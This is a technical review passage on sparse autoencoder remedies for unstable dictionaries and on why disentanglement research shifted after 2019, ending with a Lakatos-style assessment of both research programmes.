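Disentanglement researchers responded to the 2019 theorem by giving their methods information that a collection of unlabelled images lacks, such as pairs of related images. The two Gaussian factors z₁ and z₂ from earlier look the same when their axes are turned by 45 degrees. If two images differ only in z₁, by 1, the change is (1, 0) on the true axes and (0.71, −0.71) on the turned ones. A method that prefers changes in few coordinates will therefore choose the true axes, although single images fit both equally well. Known interventions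 on the factors provide the same kind of change. A few labels also rule out wrong axes, because a coordinate that mixes size with position won't match the labelled sizes.

The order of events can also help identify the true axes. Suppose z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one moment later, and z₂ has a correlation of 0.1. On the turned axes, the first variable now and the second a moment later have a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. On the true axes, the two variables are uncorrelated at every delay. This difference disappears if both factors change at the same rate.

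Some of the SAE remedies add information of this kind, while others only change what the SAE assumes.

### Better conditioned dictionaries and encoders

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps to bring it closer to the conditions in their theorems. They call the result an identifiable SAE.

The first step was to allow negative activations, so that one column can represent both a direction and its opposite. The signed version keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values. This assumes that opposite directions belong to the same feature, which is reasonable for a variable such as position in a text. It would be wrong for Elhage and colleagues' tiny network, which stored unrelated features in opposite directions.

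Next, they added a penalty that pushes columns that are active together towards being perpendicular. For each input, it takes the 2k latents with the strongest responses, which is 80 when k = 40. It is equivalent to

R = (1/80) · Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different columns among the 80. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give an R of about 79/768, or 0.10. On Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered R from 0.183 to 0.114, so the columns became nearly as spread out as random ones.

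The last step replaced the one-pass encoder with one that runs five times:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(M z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

The code starts at zero, and σ keeps the k values with the largest magnitude. Through the learned matrix M, the latents kept in one pass raise or lower the others in the next. If two columns overlap, a clearly active latent for one column can cancel the false response it causes in the latent for the other.

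The table compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in their seed. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine after matching, and code overlap is the fraction of active latents that the two runs share. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Pythia: error | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap | DINOv2: dictionary similarity | DINOv2: code overlap |
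|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed latents | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Multi-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, dictionary similarity rose from 0.61 to 0.999. The final model had the right number of latents and the right k, and its error was only 0.001, so the agreement very probably means that it recovered the true directions. But the comparison disadvantaged plain TopK. The data combined 4,096 random directions with strengths that were negative as often as positive, so an SAE with 4,096 latents that cannot be negative has only half the columns it needs. Much of the improvement came from an assumption that the data were built to satisfy.

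On Pythia, signed latents alone gave the most stable dictionary and codes, but with slightly higher error. The multi-step version had the lowest error, but its dictionary was slightly less stable than plain TopK's (0.80 against 0.81). Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck, and add that the dictionaries may be too small. Another possible explanation is that a more flexible encoder leaves more solutions that fit about equally well.

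A second synthetic dataset, whose true directions came in clusters so that some were quite similar, gives a reason to be careful with the isometry penalty. In the SAE with a one-pass encoder, the penalty cut R from 0.229 to 0.095, and dictionary similarity rose slightly, from 0.804 to 0.843. The multi-step SAE reconstructed far better and had a similarity of 0.932, but its R was 0.230 even with the penalty. The true directions were probably less perpendicular than the penalty favours.

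None of these remedies clearly helped on SAEBench. Sparse probing scores on Pythia were between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four SAEs, and plain TopK had the best score for removing spurious correlations.

### Columns built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limited where the columns can go. They worked with image models and required each column to be a weighted average of activations, with weights that are positive or zero and add up to 1. The column then lies in the convex hull of the data, the region that all such averages fill. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so they used 32,000 cluster centres cⱼ:

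dᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ cⱼ + λᵢ

Training adjusts the weights wᵢⱼ and, in the relaxed version, a small correction λᵢ. The method assumes that real features resemble activations the network produces.

On raw activations, requiring the dictionary's columns to lie in the convex hull of the data could exclude true features. If feature B never occurs without feature A, all the data lie between the directions A and A + B, so B itself is outside the hull. But Fel and colleagues standardised the activations first, which normally puts their average at zero. The hull then surrounds the origin and contains a short vector in every direction, so in principle the constraint restricts the columns' lengths but not their directions.

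The apparent improvement in stability is therefore surprisingly large. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average cosine between matched columns from different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK. Both explained about 89% of the variance. However, the relaxed version's two most similar columns were only about 13 degrees apart, compared with 43 degrees for TopK. Such near-duplicates are bad for the uniqueness of the codes.

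The initialisation may explain most of the gain in stability. In the published code, the cluster centres are fixed and column i of the dictionary starts at centre i. If two runs share the centres, their dictionaries are identical before training, and the score measures how far training has moved them apart. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) concludes that the final stability largely reflects this shared initialisation and that the hull constraint did not make runs converge faster. It also points out that cosine similarity can make dictionaries look alike when their columns cluster far from the origin. *Aligned Training* (2026) repeats the conclusion about initialisation but cites its authors' own concurrent work for it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

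Fel and colleagues also offer a proof of stability. If two datasets differ by at most ε, the distance between their dictionaries of K columns is at most

√K · ε + 2√K · ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the overall size of the smaller dataset. The second term remains when the datasets are identical. It is simply the largest distance that two dictionaries inside the hull could have, so the bound doesn't show that training is stable.

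Their better evidence comes from tests with known answers. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, such as different gems, and trained SAEs with one latent per object. With their method on DINOv2, the best latent for each object correctly indicated whether that object was present 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for TopK. With 20 objects, a latent that never activates is right 80% of the time, so TopK had learned little. This is a real improvement, but a TopK SAE that also started from cluster centres would be a fairer comparison. A dictionary of 20 latents is also too small to test superposition.

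### Penalising large weights

Penalizing the squared size of a network's weights is a standard way to favor simpler solutions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added this penalty to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The decoder columns were kept at length 1, so the penalty affected only the encoder. It adds the assumption that a latent should exist only if it is useful enough to justify its weights.

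With the penalty, the share of latents that two runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. But these percentages count only latents that survived training, and the penalty eliminated about 90% of all latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. The baseline was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap with the same rule on a larger Pythia model.

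It is unclear whether the penalty also improved steering. An AI judge rated 13.0% of steering attempts as successful with the penalty and 6.3% without it, but Jedryszek and Crook tried to steer only with latents for which a language model could write a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents met this condition without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, which is not clearly different from 6.3%.

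Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by leading to a better dictionary size. They did not test this directly by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents. A smaller dictionary may also be the wrong choice for finding rare features.

### Pairs of inputs

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of paired observations to language models, following Locatello's later work on images. Its SAE learns from the difference between the activations of two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Only three of the five concepts in each phrase change, and the training data doesn't need labels for which ones.

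The proof assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, so the difference between two activations depends only on the concepts that changed. If the concepts' directions are linearly independent, an SAE that reconstructs every difference perfectly must have found those concepts up to an invertible linear mix. The proof also requires that the SAE have no more active latents on average than the true number of changes. Any remaining mix of concepts would activate more latents than this limit allows.

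This requires that no two concepts always change together, and that the sizes of the changes vary. It also requires that the number of concepts that ever change not exceed the number of dimensions, which removes superposition from the part of the problem the SAE has to solve. In practice, the true average number of changes is unknown, as is the true L0.

Pairs can fix the nested example in which ordinary SAEs went wrong. Suppose the edit adds A to an empty input in half of the pairs, and adds B to an input that already has A in the other half. The true dictionary {A, B} needs one latent for each change. The fused dictionary {A, A + B} needs one latent to represent adding A but two to represent adding B, an average of 1.5, so sparsity now favours the true dictionary.

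The choice of pairs matters, though. If the pairs are random inputs from the original example, the true dictionary uses 0.875 latents per pair on average and the fused one uses 0.75, so the wrong dictionary is again sparser. (Both features always have strength 1 here, which violates the condition that changes vary in size.) Joshi and colleagues suggest that random pairs of prompts are good enough in practice, but two unrelated texts differ in almost everything, so the difference between two codes with 40 active latents each can have 80 active latents.

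Their experiments used pairs designed to differ in particular concepts. They measured recovery by the correlation between latents and labelled concepts after matching, where 1 is perfect. These are some of the results on Gemma-2-2B:

| Data | Paired-difference SAE | Gemma Scope SAE | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.775 |
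| Truthfulness questions | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.569 | 0.900 |

The large gain was on correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. On the three realistic datasets, the gain over the Gemma Scope SAE was 0.01 to 0.07, and a probe that used labels did better. In Mueller and colleagues' steering comparison, SAEs of this type were also less selective than TopK SAEs on both models. Joshi and colleagues do not claim that their method is better in general.

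### Order in time

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, ignoring their order. In 2025, Lubana and colleagues proposed a temporal alternative that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder containing new information. The method assumes that properties such as topic or setting change slowly, while the current word changes at every step.

This relaxes an assumption that is clearly false for text. It also suits the dense variables that sparsity handles poorly, such as a token's position, which is easy to predict from the previous token. But correlations over time can separate only variables that change in different ways. Two topics that last equally long would have the same correlations, so the order of the tokens would not show whether a latent had mixed them. The SAE would still need sparsity to separate them.

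### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, put the latents in order. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 latents alone, the first 4,000 alone, and the whole SAE. The first latents therefore have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, which should favour common and general features. This adds the assumption that features have a natural order from general to specific.

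The opening example of nested features shows why this reduces absorption. Suppose there are two latents, the inner dictionary contains only the first, and any number of latents can be active. If the dictionary is the true one and A comes first, the inner dictionary misses B on a quarter of inputs, and the total loss is 0.25. If the latent for A is instead inactive whenever B is present, the inner dictionary misses all of A + B on those inputs, and the loss rises to 0.5.

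But another solution has a lower loss than both of these. Its first column points along A + 0.62B, the best single column, and its second corrects the larger of the two remaining errors. The error is about 0.096 for the inner dictionary and 0.026 for the full one, for a total of about 0.12. The loss is therefore lower when a latent mixes A and B, which is the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found.

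A later variant, described by Jedryszek and Crook, repeatedly trains a Matryoshka SAE, keeps only the latents that contribute most to next-word prediction, and freezes their encoder directions for the next round. It settled on a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. The frozen directions cannot change between rounds, so their persistence is partly a result of the method.

### Does more agreement mean more truth?

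Two training runs can both recover the true directions only if they agree with each other. If two matched columns are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), at least one of them must be 30 degrees or more from any given true direction. So if true directions exist, the instability of ordinary SAEs is a fault. But runs can agree without recovering the true directions, as the nested features showed.

The limiting case is a dictionary fixed in advance, like the frozen random decoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Runs that share such a decoder have a dictionary similarity of exactly 1, even though its columns are unrelated to the network. Their codes could still differ, as Nelson and colleagues' theorem about stable dictionaries shows.

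In this extreme case, the problem is visible in reconstruction, because a frozen decoder explains much less of the variance than a trained one. Milder biases are harder to detect. Archetypal SAEs reconstruct about as well as TopK SAEs, but this doesn't show that the shared starting point was right, because many dictionaries can reconstruct equally well.

Some methods optimize or select for agreement between SAEs. Mutual Feature Regularization trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Gerasimov and colleagues build a pooled dictionary from the latents that recur most often. Both methods may give more useful dictionaries, but agreement between the SAEs is no longer independent evidence, because the methods favor it.

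A remedy is more convincing if runs agree despite different starting points, including different cluster centres, and if it still recovers known features when the data violate its assumption. A test of signed latents, for example, should use synthetic data in which unrelated features point in opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues' clustered data provide such a test for the isometry penalty. On those data, the SAE whose columns stayed furthest from perpendicular agreed best between seeds.

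## Did disentanglement research decline after 2019, and why?

Research on unsupervised disentanglement with VAEs probably declined after 2019, though nobody seems to have published yearly counts that would confirm it. Wider work on recovering hidden factors from data continued, often under other names, such as causal representation learning. Much of it now assumes more about the data or uses some supervision.

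### Counting the papers

The clearest count comes from *Disentangling disentanglement* (Prabhu, 2019), which found a dozen accepted papers with "disentanglement" in their titles at NeurIPS 2019, one of the largest machine learning conferences. That was under 1% of the roughly 1,400 accepted papers, so the topic was small even when it was fashionable. A workshop on disentanglement at the 2017 conference had more than 20 papers and talks. The two numbers measure different things, and neither covers any year after 2019.

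Keyword statistics from ICLR, another major conference, cover more years. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) lists the 20 most common keywords for each year. A keyword near the bottom of such a list can drop out because of a few papers, so its disappearance doesn't show that research on the topic collapsed. "Variational autoencoder" entered the list in 2019 and left in 2020, just after the critical study, but "stochastic gradient descent" entered and left in the same years, and researchers certainly didn't stop using that.

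González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, mapped the abstracts of 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024. They concluded that VAEs and generative adversarial networks (another kind of image generator) went out of fashion while diffusion models became fashionable. This is better evidence because it covers eight conferences, but it is about VAEs, which researchers use for many purposes and which disentanglement doesn't require. González-Márquez and Kobak also sorted papers into 45 subjects, based on the 200 most frequent keywords. The subjects include autoencoders, with 330 papers, and causality, with 202, but not disentanglement. This suggests that disentanglement was never a large topic at ICLR, but it can't show whether the topic shrank, because the keywords come from all eight years together.

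*ICLR2023 OpenReviewData*, a public tally of submissions, doesn't list disentanglement among the 50 most common keywords for 2023 either. The broader keyword "representation learning" rose from fourth place to third. Rankings also don't reflect the conference's growth from 2,594 submissions in 2020 (Paper Copilot, *Venue Summary*) to 4,966 in 2023. A topic with the same number of papers every year would have lost nearly half its share in that time. There was still enough work on disentanglement for Wang, Chen and colleagues to survey it in *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022).

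### Before and after the 2019 study

The methods and metrics in the 2019 study show the growth before 2019. Of the six methods it compared, β-VAE dates from 2017 and the other five from 2018. Five of its six metrics also date from 2018.

The study won a best-paper award at ICML 2019, a third major conference. Google released the code and more than 10,000 trained models, which Bachem said was so that other researchers could build on them. NeurIPS hosted a disentanglement challenge later that year, and Bachem alone had three papers on the subject there. Some of the field's critics were therefore also among its most active researchers in 2019.

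Researchers in the field then moved in several directions. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues wrote that the results showed "an overall need for supervision". They recommended using a few labels or weak supervision, meaning indirect information such as knowing that two images are related. Several of the β-VAE researchers, including Higgins, continued to work without supervision and proposed choosing between trained models by their stability. This resembles the current use of agreement between seeds to judge SAEs.

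The turn to weak supervision was partly a return to older practice after a fairly short attempt to do without supervision. In their longer 2020 paper, Locatello and colleagues note that unsupervised algorithms had at first done poorly in realistic settings, so most other work had used some form of supervision, and they cite examples from as early as 2014.

The newer methods needed less supervision. Earlier methods required knowing which factors differed between two images, while Locatello's 2020 method assumes only that few factors differ. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) suggests this assumption may be justified because natural environments usually change through a few factors at a time.

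Researchers in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) had made a similar move before the 2019 theorem. Their impossibility result dates from 1999, and by 2016 some were using data whose statistics change over time. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have a variance of 1 in one stretch of a recording, and the first factor's variance rises to 4 in the next. If a model rotates the axes by 45 degrees, its two variables are uncorrelated in the first stretch but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. Anyone who knows where the second stretch begins can therefore reject the rotated axes. Later work combined this kind of information with VAEs.

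Causal representation learning drops the assumption that factors are independent. In *Toward causal representation learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2021) define it as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. They note that most research on causality starts with the variables already given. Locatello, Bauer and Schölkopf also co-wrote the 2019 study.

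Object-centric models give each object in a scene its own group of variables, so a picture with three apples doesn't need one fixed list of factors for the whole image. Locatello was also the lead author of the 2020 paper on slot attention, one of the best-known methods of this kind.

Meanwhile, other researchers trained ever larger models to generate images or predict text, with no penalty for mixing factors. In the ICLR tally, "diffusion model" rose from 173rd place in 2022 to 14th in 2023, and "large language model" rose from 208th to 32nd. A user can use a text prompt to get a red apple instead of a green one from such an image model, which weakened one practical reason for wanting a separate variable for colour.

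### Why did interest move?

The dates don't fit well with the simplest explanation, that the theorem ended the field. A similar result for nonlinear ICA was almost 20 years old when β-VAE appeared, and it hadn't stopped researchers from attempting disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also wrote that their theorem did not make disentanglement impossible in practice. According to González-Márquez and Kobak, GANs, recurrent networks and adversarial examples also lost popularity at ICLR, and no impossibility theorem caused those declines.

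The dozen papers at NeurIPS 2019 are weak evidence about the study's effect, because they were submitted in May 2019, a month after Google publicised it, and most were probably begun earlier. The study could still have reduced the number of papers in 2020 or 2021. Its experiments may have done more than the theorem to discourage new penalties for VAEs, because anyone proposing one now had to show an improvement larger than the variation between random seeds.

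Researchers in the field complained about the lack of practical gains. Burns, Sarna and colleagues wrote in *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding* (2021) that generative disentanglement methods did not scale to large datasets. They tried contrastive learning instead, which trains a network to give altered copies of one image similar representations and other images different ones. Their results were again sensitive to the initial weights, and disentanglement sometimes reduced performance on other tasks. Locatello, Bauer and Schölkopf, with Dittadi, Träuble and others, also raised the question of scale in the abstract of *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*.

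There was also evidence of benefits. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), which Locatello and Bachem co-wrote, acknowledged that it was sometimes unclear whether reported gains came from disentanglement, and tested the claim on a large scale. Locatello and colleagues cited it among the positive results in 2020. But a benefit on visual puzzles is less compelling than a general improvement in image classification or generation.

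That makes it hard to separate the lack of practical gains from the pull of large models, since researchers tend to move to whatever works better. But the boom in large language models can't have started the decline, because VAEs had left ICLR's top 20 keywords by the 2020 conference, well before that boom. The keywords that entered in 2021 included "contrastive learning" and "self-supervised learning", so the first competitors were probably other ways of learning representations without labels, with large generative models coming later.

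There is strong evidence that much of the research, at least on theory, continued under other names, because the same people did it. Locatello's 2021 thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, includes the 2019 study and later work on weak supervision in its section on disentanglement. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) presents causal representation learning as a way to build interpretable models, which was also an aim of disentanglement.

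Some researchers kept the name "disentanglement". *Disentanglement via latent quantization* appeared at NeurIPS in 2023, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reviews a series of proofs since 2021 that certain structural assumptions make factors identifiable. Several of these assume sparsity. In Moran's 2021 result, for example, the decoder is sparse, so each part of the output depends on only a few latent variables. SAEs make a different assumption, that few latents are active on each input, though each active latent can change the whole activation. In both cases, sparsity replaced independence as the way to choose between rotated solutions. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) continues this line of work.

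Still, more than the name changed, because researchers gave up on learning factors from unlabelled images alone. A search for "disentanglement" in titles would miss much of the continuing research, but counting every paper on causal representation learning would overstate how much of the original project survived.

The most plausible explanation is that disentanglement had attracted people with different aims, and each group found something that suited it better. People who wanted useful features could turn to contrastive learning, and people who wanted to generate images could turn to diffusion models. Theorists turned to settings where they could prove that the factors are identifiable. The 2019 study probably sped up the theorists' move, since it had recommended stating assumptions explicitly, but it probably had less to do with the other two.

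### Sparse autoencoders from 2023 to 2026

SAE research has moved faster than disentanglement research did. There is no good yearly count for it, so its popularity has to be judged from what researchers in the field write. agarriga, an interpretability researcher, dates the invention of SAEs for language models to 2023, when a team led by Cunningham and another at Anthropic both published work on them, and the peak of enthusiasm to 2024. That year Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE latent. Researchers also scaled SAEs to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and introduced several new architectures.

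Criticism of SAEs came quickly, with the absorption study, the experiments on formal languages and the complaint that SAEs had shown no practical advantage all appearing in 2024. The tests on randomly initialised transformers, the comparisons of seeds and the unfavourable results on probing and steering followed in 2025, within two years of the first SAE papers on language models. Criticism of disentanglement took slightly longer. The forerunner of β-VAE appeared in 2016 and the study of 12,000 models in 2019.

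The criticism of SAEs came in many separate papers, each testing one or two claims, and none proved a general impossibility result. Public SAEs helped make these smaller studies possible. Chanin and colleagues, for example, used Gemma Scope to study absorption without first training hundreds of SAEs. Disentanglement researchers had no comparable collection of trained models until the 2019 study.

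In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. According to agarriga, Lee Sharkey's group gave up SAEs for theoretical reasons and began decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. Other groups kept using SAEs. When researchers trace how a model arrives at an answer, they can add a term for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct and see how much the answer depends on it. agarriga writes that Anthropic did this in its large study of how one of its models computes.

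Theoretical work has grown in the meantime. The clearest personal link between the two fields is Locatello, who led the 2019 study and co-wrote the 2026 paper on SAE identifiability. Nelson and colleagues compare the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same data to non-identifiability in disentanglement, citing the 2019 study. Mueller and colleagues cite methods from causal representation learning alongside Gemma Scope. Some of the theoretical work that moved out of disentanglement has therefore become part of interpretability research.

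SAEs may be harder to displace than disentanglement was. Large models drew attention away from disentanglement because they competed with it. SAE researchers study these models, so wider use of large models increases demand for ways to understand them. Researchers could still meet that demand with other tools, such as linear probes.

### Progressive or degenerating?

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, called a research programme progressive if changes to its theory lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only make the theory fit results it had failed to predict.

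Disentanglement research began with the predictions that disentangled representations would be useful if someone could produce them, and that networks could learn them without labels. Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) supported the first prediction with an artificial task. Every black-box learning algorithm tried on it had failed, but the task became feasible when a network received fully disentangled inputs. Bengio also saw encouraging signs that unsupervised algorithms were already reducing the entanglement of the factors. He thought a variant of them might eventually succeed at the task, though it might take quite different algorithms. Methods like β-VAE later pursued the second prediction, which failed.

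By 2018 the unsupervised programme was showing signs of degenerating. Researchers kept adding new penalties to the VAE, and four of the six metrics in the 2019 study came from teams that had also proposed one of its methods. Researchers were implicitly predicting that each new penalty would separate the factors better than the last, but the overlapping scores in the 2019 study contradicted this. The dozen papers at NeurIPS 2019 therefore show that the programme was popular, but not whether it was progressing.

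The work with explicit assumptions has done better by Lakatos's standard. Its theorems predict which extra information should be enough to recover the factors, and experiments can test these predictions. For example, Locatello's 2020 study of image pairs found that pairs differing in a few factors were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably on standard datasets. But most such tests use generated images with known factors, and it is harder to test whether real photographs satisfy the assumptions. So the programme became more progressive as it became less fashionable, though mainly on generated images.

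SAE research has a mixed record. Work on superposition in 2022 raised the possibility that neurons with several meanings hide sparse directions with one meaning each. Researchers then found many latents with a recognisable meaning, and changing some of them altered a model's behaviour as predicted. This was a success, although latents in random networks can also be easy to describe. Researchers expected probes on a few latents to beat ordinary probes when labels are scarce or the test data is unfamiliar, but they did not. There is little support so far for the hope that a large enough SAE would give a single complete list of features.

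How researchers respond to these failures matters more than the failures themselves. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is a progressive response because Peng and colleagues derived predictions about which latents should recur and tested them, with partial success on text embeddings. Nelson and colleagues also made a testable prediction, that their changes to the SAE would make separate runs agree. The full set of changes did not raise agreement on Pythia-160M, and the next version of the theory has to explain why.

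The argument that SAEs are good for discovery, and that probing was the wrong test, could be either progressive or degenerating. Its defenders made it after the probing results, as one would expect of a programme explaining away a failure. It would become progressive if it led to a prediction that could fail, for example that investigators with an SAE will find a flaw planted in a model faster than equally skilled investigators with only simpler tools.
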